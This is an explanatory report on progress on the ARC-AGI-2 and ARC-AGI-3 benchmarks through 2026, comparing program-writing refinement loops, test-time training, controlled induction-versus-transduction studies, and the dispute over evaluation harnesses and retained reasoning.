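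In September 2025, Eric Pang built a solver that uses DreamCoder's idea of a growing library. The solver saves the programs it writes for earlier tasks. When a new task arrives, it puts the saved programs that best fit the examples into the prompt, so the model can adapt them. Using xAI's Grok 4 to write the programs, the solver scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 per task.

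A library of stored programs helps more when the new puzzles resemble the old ones. Nguyen and Trinh searched 11,997 stored programs and found none that reproduced all the examples of any public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task. Putting three retrieved programs into the prompt lowered the number of correct attempts from 54 to 48 out of 328. The difference is small, and Pang's model may have been better at reusing parts of programs that did not fit the new puzzle.

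### Instructions in English

Also in September 2025, Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* described a new version of his solver that used English instead of Python. Many ARC-AGI-2 rules can be described in a sentence or two but need long, fragile code. Grok 4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. If none gets every example right, it revises each of the best five separately. If that fails too, it reads five of the highest-scoring sets together and writes five new ones that can combine their ideas. The solver therefore tries at most 40 sets of instructions per task, compared with Greenblatt's 2,048 programs.

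Nothing can execute an English instruction exactly, so a language model has to follow it on each example input and produce the grid. Comparing that grid with the expected one is still exact, but a mismatch could mean that the model made a mistake, not that the rule is wrong. If the model follows a correct instruction without error 90% of the time, it gets all three examples right in 73% of cases, and in 10% of those cases it still gets the test wrong. A correct Python function passes the examples every time and applies the same rule to the test.

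A match is also weaker evidence, because a model can fill in what the instructions leave out. "Turn the shape green and move it one step to the right" doesn't specify what happens to cells that cross the edge of the grid. A model would probably drop them, but it might wrap them round on one grid and not on another. The Python function above also got the edge wrong, but it did so consistently, and the check exposed the error.

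Testing instructions also takes more computation. Checking 40 sets of instructions against three examples can require 120 further runs of a language model, while testing a Python function takes a fraction of a second.

Berman's English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was 3.4 points, or about four tasks, higher than that of Pang's Python version, which used the same model. Berman's version cost $30.40 a task, nearly eight times as much as Pang's. Pang's solver also has a library and searches differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language. Still, it suggests that exact execution mainly saved money, and that the gain in accuracy over Grok 4 alone, which scored about 16%, came from proposing, testing and revising solutions in either language.

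Both solvers lost most of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues found that all seven systems tested on both lost between 23% and 77% of their first score.

### The same loop around stronger models

Pang and Berman held the lead for about two months. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook both on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. The company Poetiq then built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that achieved a verified score of 54%, which IntuitionLabs dates to 5 December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31%. The loop added 23 points and raised the cost from about $0.81 to about $31 a task, a factor of 38.

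The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's solver, in which a model writes code for the task, software runs and checks it, and the model fixes the errors. The solver then combines several independent runs into a final answer. An observer objected that the solver might not transfer to real applications, and Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. ARC Prize wrote that "refinement is intelligence" in its review of 2025, which took such refinement loops as its theme.

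In February 2026, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* tested three commercial models in a session where they could run code while they worked, instead of only submitting a finished program. The agent, written in 350 lines of Python, scored 85.28% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the same models reasoning in text alone, it raised the scores of two of them by 10 and 20 points.

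| Loop | Model | Gain on ARC-AGI-2 over the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pang, September 2025 | Grok 4 | about 10 points |
| Berman, September 2025 (English) | Grok 4 | about 13 points |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 points |
| Symbolica, February 2026 (public tasks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 points |
| Symbolica, February 2026 (public tasks) | GPT-5.2 | 10 points |

These gains include the effect of additional attempts and voting. Measuring what the interpreter adds would require giving the model the same budget without the interpreter.

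### The 2026 competition

Competition entries run offline on fixed hardware, so they cannot call a commercial model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks for 2026, the last year of official contests on this version. ARC Prize published the results on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams passed the target, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second. All the winning solutions are open source.

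Chen's system scored above 90% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks without internet access, which shows that such a score no longer requires a company's largest model. It is unclear how much of the result came from running programs, because neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains Chen's method. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but these categories cover most of the methods that anyone has tried on these puzzles.

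Frieder gives a clearer account of a top-ranked entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the same family as the one Nguyen and Trinh tested. Several agents work on each puzzle independently, each writing and testing transformation programs in its own workspace, so a wrong idea in one workspace does not affect the others. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The model can therefore change an answer after the programs have run, so an exact check does not determine the final answer.

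Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the machine. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, and the contest allows four L4 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. The model consists largely of "experts", small subnetworks of which only a few process each token. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the weights of the others in three bits each, and then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Speed also matters, because the limit of twelve hours for 240 tasks leaves about twelve minutes of one graphics card per task. To generate text faster, a small extra network drafts the next few tokens for the large model to check.

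Running programs can take extra time because the server may have to reprocess the agent's whole transcript each time a program returns a result. Frieder changed the server to keep each session's state between calls. Nguyen and Trinh had earlier worked without this change, and when they asked Qwen3.8-27B for a program in a separate request after each answer, rereading the context used about 1.8 of the twelve hours, and the score fell from 26.81 to 21.39.

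One of the submissions Frieder selected for final scoring also used weights trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents at work. He concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the score came from a combination of many design, inference and training choices.

Frieder entered almost the same system in the contest on ARC-AGI-3, whose interactive games come without instructions, and scored 75.56 on its public leaderboard with a single larger graphics card and nine hours. The games have no example pairs to run a program on, so an agent tests a hypothesis about the rules by making a few moves and observing the result. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, these files let the agent continue when its earlier reasoning no longer fits. The system does not train its weights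 on the test games, so everything it learns about a game goes into its text and files.

### What running the code adds

Nguyen and Trinh measured the symbolic part most cleanly, because they added it to answers that already existed. Qwen3.8-27B reasons in text and never wrote Python on its own in 344 attempts. After each answer, they asked it to write the same rule as a Python function and ran the function on the examples. The scores below are for the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with no time limit.

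| What the solver submits | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 38.47 |
| One answer and the output of its program, if the program passes | 48.47 |
| Two separately reasoned answers | 49.86 |
| The best two from both attempts, with passing programs first | 54.03 |

A checked program was almost as useful as a second full attempt and took much less computation. In a related run, writing the programs took 4.5% of the generated tokens, and using them corrected the answers to nine test inputs without making any correct answers wrong. Programs help partly because a function does not make copying errors in a large grid. When Nguyen and Trinh added programs, their score on the semi-private tasks rose from 33.61 to 37.22, but this gain is within the variation they expect between single runs.

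Sending the errors back helped less. Nguyen and Trinh gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a tool to test a program on the examples up to twice before answering. In a trial on 172 test inputs, 87 programs passed at the first check and 25 more at the second. But over a full twelve-hour rehearsal, the model solved 60.47% of the inputs with the tool and 59.88% without it. The gap was larger halfway through, at 56.98% against 52.91%, so the tool may have saved time more than it added solutions. The experiment also used a weak version of the loop, with at most two checks at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

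Frieder's agents can test programs from start to finish. They reached 87.22, while Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67 with the same base model, hardware and time limit. The difference of about 30 points is too large to be luck, but it also reflects the refiner, the reinforcement learning and better compression. Switching off only the interpreter in Frieder's system would show how much of the gap comes from running code.

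An interpreter can add little to the highest scores on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% without an interpreter loop, leaving about five of the 120 tasks unsolved. Models reasoning in text have also caught up with each earlier loop. OpenAI's o3 passed Greenblatt's score within months, Gemini 3 passed Pang's and Berman's, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% two months after Poetiq reached 54%.

The symbolic part now matters mostly for smaller models and tighter budgets. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 49.31 on the public evaluation tasks when it answered directly with no time limit. With agents that run code, a compressed version of it came within two points of the 89.2% that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June 2026. If the hardware costs what it cost the 2025 winner, Frieder's system costs about $0.20 a task, while Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort cost $2.74 a task and scored 72.1%. The comparison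 somewhat favors Frieder's system, since commercial prices cover more than hardware and the $0.20 leaves out his training runs.

Running code does not help a model that never writes anything close to the right program. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3-8B on up to 10,000 programs and had it write 120 programs for 15 public evaluation tasks. None of them passed the examples. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B, with three chances to run code per attempt, solved 5 of 20 inputs, while direct answers solved 7 in one run and 4 in another. The agent used most of its calls to explore the grids, which left less of its short reasoning limit for working out the rule.

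## Comparisons with matched training data or computation

Leaderboards rank whole systems, so the gap between two entries, such as Frieder's and that of Nguyen and Trinh, can have several causes. A few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the method by holding the training data, the model or the budget fixed.

### Seven new combinations of familiar operations

Ouellette ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. The solvers learned 14 simple grid rules built from six operations: mirroring the grid horizontally or vertically, turning every non-black cell green, and shifting everything one cell right, up or down. Six of the rules use one operation and eight combine two. The test consists of seven rules absent from training, including the recolour-and-shift puzzle, and some of them chain three operations. Ouellette generated all the grids by running known programs, so the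 training data of the networks trained from scratch is fully known.

Ouellette's own solver, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time in a language of 34 primitives. A transformer takes the example grids and the result of every instruction so far, and gives a probability to each possible next instruction. The solver keeps the instructions with a probability above 1% and puts the resulting partial programs in a queue, ranked by the product of their instructions' probabilities. It then takes the most probable program and runs its newest instruction. If the result matches the example output, the search ends. Otherwise the transformer uses the result to propose further instructions.

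The queue lets the solver recover from a mistake. Suppose the network gives one opening instruction a probability of 0.90 and another 0.08, but its best continuation of the first has a probability of only 0.05. The longer program scores 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is below 0.08, so the solver tries the other opening next.

Feeding results back can also turn an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one. In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, once the solver has made the figure green, it only has to shift the figure to the right, a rule the network was trained on.

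Ouellette compared GridCoder 2 with four alternatives:

- The same network without the search, which always takes the most probable next token.
- The original GridCoder, which searches without seeing intermediate results and uses a higher-level language.
- Omni-ARC, a test-time training system that came second in the 2024 competition. It votes over eight predicted grids. Its language model, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters, normally starts with knowledge from web text, so Ouellette discarded those weights and trained it from scratch on the 14 rules.
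- An open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the Python. This model kept its pretraining.

Each method had three minutes per instance and ten instances of each test rule. The program-writing networks trained on 200,000 pairs of grids and the test-time training model on 800,000.

| Test rule | GridCoder 2 | Same network, no search | Original GridCoder | Test-time training | AlphaEvolve |
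| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shift right, turn green | 100% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| 2. Mirror horizontally, shift right | 80% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 3. Shift diagonally up and right | 100% | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 4. Rotate by 180 degrees | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Mirror horizontally, shift right, mirror vertically | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 6. Turn green, shift diagonally | 60% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
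| 7. Shift left | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All seven (median of five runs) | 80% | 10% | 43% | 10% | 14% |

The gap between the first two columns is the most informative because both use the same network and language. The network rarely ranked the right program first, but it usually gave that program enough probability for the search to reach it within three minutes, and the exact check then recognised it. Ouellette did not test a method in between, such as sampling many programs from the network and checking each one, so the results don't show how much of the 70-point gap comes from the search and how much from the check. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives some evidence on sampling. Drawing up to ten programs per problem raised the scores of models that write programs, but it was a very inefficient way to find program structures absent from their training. However, ten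 is few compared with the thousands that other solvers draw.

The comparison with the original GridCoder suggests that feedback helps most on the longest programs, as in rules 5 and 6, although the difference in language also plays a part. AlphaEvolve was slow. On rule 1, it identified the recolouring immediately but never found the shift.

### Where test-time training gets its success

A score of 10% is hard to reconcile with the results of test-time training in competitions. Ouellette therefore ran a second experiment that restored the parts removed from Omni-ARC. The numbered columns are the seven test rules.

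| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained weights, with test-time training | 90% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Pretrained weights, without it | 50% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Trained from scratch, all augmentations | 40% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 36% |
| Trained from scratch, restricted augmentations | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

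The first three versions use rotated and mirrored copies of the training puzzles, and some of those copies follow rules used in the test. Mirroring a "shift right" puzzle produces a "shift left" puzzle, which is rule 7, and rotating one of the two-step training rules produces rule 2. Augmentation added 180 points, summed over the seven rules, to the version trained from scratch. Rules 2 and 7 account for 150 of those points, and rule 1 accounts for the other 30. No training rule both recolours and shifts, so geometric copies cannot explain the gain on rule 1, but that gain is only three more successes in ten.

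The pretrained weights brought a much larger gain. Ouellette thinks that test-time training mostly draws out knowledge already in the model, and found no substantial evidence that the model learns new tasks at test time. The low score without pretraining supports this. But on rules 5 and 6, which chain three operations, the pretrained model solved almost no instances without test-time training, and 80% and 90% with it. If the model could already perform the separate operations, test-time training helped combine them. Nobody can check whether Qwen2's training data included those exact combinations.

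The intact system also outscored GridCoder 2, 90% to 80%. So search did better when both methods were limited to 14 rules, but worse once the neural method could use a general language model's knowledge.

### Is the test fair to both sides?

One objection is that a half-billion-parameter model trained from scratch is a poor stand-in for a modern model. Its narrow training matters more than its size, since GridCoder 2's transformer has only eight layers and the same Qwen2 model did well in the 2024 competition. With 14 rules, a network that predicts grids can do well in training by identifying which one applies, and nothing rewards it for learning how rules combine.

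GridCoder 2 also received more information from the same rules. Its network trained on the correct programs, split into single instructions, while the test-time training model received only finished grids. The programs show that different rules share the same parts.

The search has another advantage because its language contains every instruction that the seven test rules need. Ouellette also tested GridCoder 2 on real puzzles, after adding 11 primitives and six training tasks. The language could then express at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, largely because it could not yet detect objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them, or 1.5% of the training set, and the network without search solved five.

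*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) measures the value of such a head start in a different field, finding equations that fit data. It compares a search over a fixed library of terms with a language model on 516 cases, using the same tasks and random seeds for both. With the full library, the language model solved only two or three cases that the search missed. Removing exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and free-power terms from the library substantially increased the number of cases that only the language model solved. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on which terms a person put in the library.

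A system can also learn its own language for writing programs. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) trained every model from scratch on the same number of batches, and nearly all of them were close to perfect on problems like those in training. On new compositions of two functions, test-time training scored 14%, while gradient search over programs in the learned language scored 91%. On shifts longer than any in training, test-time training scored 0% and gradient search scored 99%. This answers the objection about hand-made operations, at least on small synthetic problems. The programs are discrete but a network interprets them, which complicates the contrast between neural and symbolic methods. By the test adopted at the start, this is not explicit symbolic search, but the result suggests that a program-like form can help even without exact rules outside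 the network.

### One model trained to write programs and to predict grids

Li and colleagues came closer to equal training. Both of their models started from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and learned from the same synthetic puzzles. They wrote 100 programs by hand, each of which solves one ARC-AGI-1 training task and generates new inputs for it. Language models then varied and recombined these programs to create 100,000 puzzles. The induction model learned to write the Python program for each puzzle, and the transduction model learned to produce the output grid.

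On the 400 public evaluation tasks, induction solved 11.07% and transduction 13.5%. A combined system, which used transduction only when induction found no program that fitted the examples, solved 19.5%. The combined system can solve only tasks that at least one of the models solves, so at most about 5% of the tasks (11.07 + 13.5 − 19.5) were solved by both models. Each model failed on more than half of the tasks the other solved.

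Any two networks with different random starting weights will disagree on some tasks, so Li and colleagues trained many induction models and many transduction models. Models of the same type tended to solve the same tasks, but knowing which tasks an induction model solved did not help much in predicting which ones a transduction model would solve. On ConceptARC, induction was better at counting, and transduction was better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

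Which method scored higher overall depended on the data and the budget. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of the synthetic puzzles instead of the weaker GPT-4o mini, induction rose to 18.78% and transduction only to 15.25%. With 400,000 puzzles and 20,000 sampled programs per task, induction reached 38%. Transduction scored about 29% alone, and 43% with test-time training and a comparison of answers across altered versions of the puzzle. The two methods together solved 56.75%. With only a few hundred programs per task, induction fell to 14%, against 32.25% for transduction without test-time training, so predicting grids looks far better at a small budget but not at a larger one.

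Competition entries showed the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best entries using only one of the two methods scored around 40%, and that all the top-scoring entries combined both. Li and colleagues report that adding their models to the test-time training system of Akyürek and colleagues raised its score from 47.1% to 61.9%.

Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data both models would, in theory, converge on the same answers, so the difference between them reflects what each learns from finite training. Models with far more training may therefore overlap more than these did.

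Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, repeated part of the comparison with other small models, testing each on fresh examples of rule families it had trained on. Writing a program beat predicting the grid every time, by 52.3% to 44.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 59.0% to 33.7% for a larger Qwen model that uses only part of its network for each token, and 16.1% to 0% for Google's T5Gemma. Because the rules were familiar, these scores are weak evidence about novel tasks. On the original ARC-AGI evaluation tasks, no model scored above 3.5%. Qwen3 trained on small grids scored 68.5% on small grids and 24.3% on large ones with the same rules. Induction should have a clear advantage when grid size changes, because a correct program for most such rules works at any size.

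### Symbolic hints for Grok 4

In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues kept the main language model, xAI's Grok 4, fixed and added symbolic processing around it. Ordinary code first splits each grid into objects and measures them. OpenAI's o4-mini then looks for any of 22 hand-designed patterns, such as filling the holes in an object, and the system keeps those that recur across the examples. Grok 4 receives these patterns as hints and writes the answer grid. The full system samples three to ten answer grids and takes a vote on each cell.

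| Version | Score on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4, one answer | 15.0% |
| Repeated sampling and a vote | 17.5% |
| Symbolic hints, one answer | 20.5% |
| Hints, repeated sampling and a vote | 24.4% |

Hints alone improved results more than sampling alone, and sampling helped slightly more with hints than without. Each difference is only a few tasks, though, and the gap between hints alone and sampling alone is about four of the 120.

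Das and colleagues warn that the ablation is not a complete proof at matched compute, because the hints add preprocessing and context as well as structure. The preprocessing includes five rounds of pattern detection by o4-mini and object descriptions by Claude Opus 4, so the "symbolic" versions also benefit from two extra neural models. Other models scored between 4.9% and 18.3% at similar token counts, but comparing them with the whole system changes the model along with the method. Most of the team works for CoreThink AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its reasoning layer improves other companies' models. The code is public, which makes the result easier to check.

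Grok 4 usually writes the final grid itself, and no exact check decides whether it is right. The experiment therefore supports giving a neural model symbolic descriptions of a puzzle, but it doesn't show that explicit search is necessary. Adding Berman's English-language solver, which scored 26.6% alone, raised the score to 30.8%, so these two systems also solved partly different tasks.

### Matched tests with stronger models

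All of these models are far behind those that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The best matched evidence on stronger models comes from logic problems. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), Batzoglou gives a model several small worlds, each a list of objects with their properties and relations, and marks the objects that belong to an unknown concept. The model must write one logical formula, such as "x has property P, and stands in relation R to something with property Q", that picks out exactly the marked objects in every world.

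The control runs the same model on the same question up to six times and keeps the formula that fits best. The other system also makes up to six calls, but it gives the model the best formula so far and the objects that formula gets wrong. Between calls, a symbolic program repairs the formula, for instance by adding a condition that excludes wrongly included objects. This system fitted more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and needed fewer calls. The table shows five models on a set of 64 hard problems.

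| Model | Fits every given world: repeated prompts | Fits every given world: feedback and repair | Right on new worlds: repeated prompts | Right on new worlds: feedback and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
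| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

The gains mostly disappear on new worlds. GPT-5.6 Terra's gain shrinks from 25 points to 4.7, or three problems, and Grok 4.5 does worse with feedback. Many of the extra formulas fit the given worlds by adding special cases, just as a program can fit every ARC example and still fail the test. Both systems use the exact check to choose a formula, so the comparison measures what feedback and repair add to checking, not the value of the check itself.

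Batzoglou also ran Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, without a language model for up to 30 minutes per problem. With templates designed for this benchmark, it solved 59.7% of a broader set of 300 problems and was right on new worlds for 54.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with feedback and repair fitted 67.3% of those problems but was right on new worlds for only 35.7%. The templates favour short formulas, which generalised better. On the 64 hard problems, Z3 solved only 28.1%, well below the best language models. Across all pairings of a model with a hard problem, only the language-model system succeeded in 115, only Z3 in 23, and both in 67.

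*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tests whether an agent plays the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 better if it writes a program that predicts the effect of each move. The score, which has a maximum of 100, measures how few moves the agent needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.07 by direct reasoning and 88.49 when it could ask a second agent to build such a program. Automatic repair made the programs much more accurate, but that version scored only 83.07. Each of these scores comes from a single run. When the study was repeated with GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and other models, every version averaged at least 98.68. A program still reduced the number of moves for the GPT models, but it could hardly raise scores that were already so close to the maximum.

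Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found that with GPT-5.5, agents that described the game in text outscored agents that had to maintain a program without a fixed testing procedure. Agents that received tools for checking their program exactly against recorded moves ranked first in all four main settings, at a much higher cost. Every agent could run Python, so the study does not compare agents that can run code with agents that cannot.

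None of these studies gives a leading 2026 model the same token budget on hidden ARC-AGI puzzles with and without an exact checker. It is therefore unknown how much of the frontier scores an interpreter could replace, or whether the strongest models still fail on different puzzles when they write programs than when they answer directly. ARC-AGI-2 can no longer settle either question for the best models, because they leave too few tasks unsolved to distinguish a real difference from chance.

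## Interactive games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, makes a move and sees the resulting grid. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the controls do or how to win. There are no example pairs, so the player has to produce its own examples by moving, and unnecessary moves lower the score.

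### The games and the score

Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any one cell. Nothing on the grid changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. A game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial so easy that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Players need only Core Knowledge, which here includes gravity, bouncing and the idea that some objects pursue goals.

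The designers also tried to make each game unlike the others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test uses the idea behind minimum description length to judge novelty, because two games with a short joint solution must share many of their rules.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans solve 100% of the games follows from how the designers chose them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that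 the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

The score for one level compares a, the number of moves the agent made, with h, roughly the median number among the people who finished that level:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If people need 20 moves and the agent takes 40, S is (20/40)² = 0.25, so twice the human number of moves earns a quarter of the credit. An agent that takes 100 moves earns 4%. That is the least a completed level can earn in the official tests, because the organisers stop an agent at five times the human figure. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. (The formula printed in the organisers' paper squares the limit too, which would allow 1.32, but their text sets the maximum at 115%.)

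Later levels count for more. The first level has weight 1, the second weight 2, and so on, and the score for a game is the weighted average, which cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels with a human figure of 20 moves each. An agent takes 20, 20, 40 and 100 moves on the first four and fails the fifth. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.04 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 26%

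Blind search does badly under these rules. With five keys there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. Testing a wrong program on a static puzzle takes a symbolic solver a few microseconds, but testing a wrong plan in the game uses up moves. The organisers also ran random players on the games for a million steps and required that none of them finish any level beyond the tutorial. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries still searched inside the games. StochasticGoose, by the research group Tufa Labs, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Blind Squirrel, which built a graph of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%.

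The score counts only moves, not reasoning or running code. A player that has worked out the rules can therefore test many plans in its own model of the game without adding to its move count, then carry out one. In Chollet's terms, the moves measure experience, while computation appears only in the cost that the organisers report beside the score.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6, which had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, raised the record to 7.78%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, finished five public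 games that no model had beaten before. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% in November, according to ARC Prize's list of results.

The jump from 30% to almost 100% came partly from a better model and partly from a change in the harness, the software that feeds a model the task, stores its memory and gives it tools. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and shortens long conversations by replacing older text with a summary.

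| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% or 79% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The organisers' list gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Its 97.72% for Fable 5.2 must come from the provider adapter, because it is far above every reported standard score. Faisal gives the standard score as 81.2%, while Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The list has no standard score for Fable 5.2 that would show which is right. With either figure, Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 in the standard harness but lower with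 the adapter, so which model ranks first depends on the harness.

### The dispute over the harness

When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is enough for at most 42 grids, since each grid has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character.

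OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, as in OpenAI's own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, though some coverage compared that score with the 38.3%.

ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also quotes Chollet, who was more accommodating. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are "available to all API users". He said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

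The organisers had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, they hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on all the public games. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model search its own history of moves with Python code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The organisers concluded that gains on games the builders had seen do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither game is among the three they name as the builders' starting point. These results are better evidence that a harness can greatly improve scores on one game and have no effect on another. The 97.1% also shows that the model could read the grids well enough to win.

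Retained reasoning is a different kind of help because it contains nothing that a person worked out about the games. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a test that erases the model's thoughts is not obviously fairer. The standard harness does measure whether a model can write down everything it needs for the next move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends it by arguing that a future general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. The organisers now publish both scores.

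### GPT-6 Astra at each level of effort

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave only the 99.9%. Many reports then set it beside GPT-5.6's 7.8% without mentioning that the harness had changed, a mistake that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits its own coverage made. On the semi-private games, ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table gives the scores, and the total cost of each run to the nearest $100:

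| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

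Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. One plausible reason is that a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to rebuild its understanding of the game before every move, and longer thinking helps it do so. More effort also often cost less in total, presumably because a model that understands the game makes fewer moves and so reads fewer grids.

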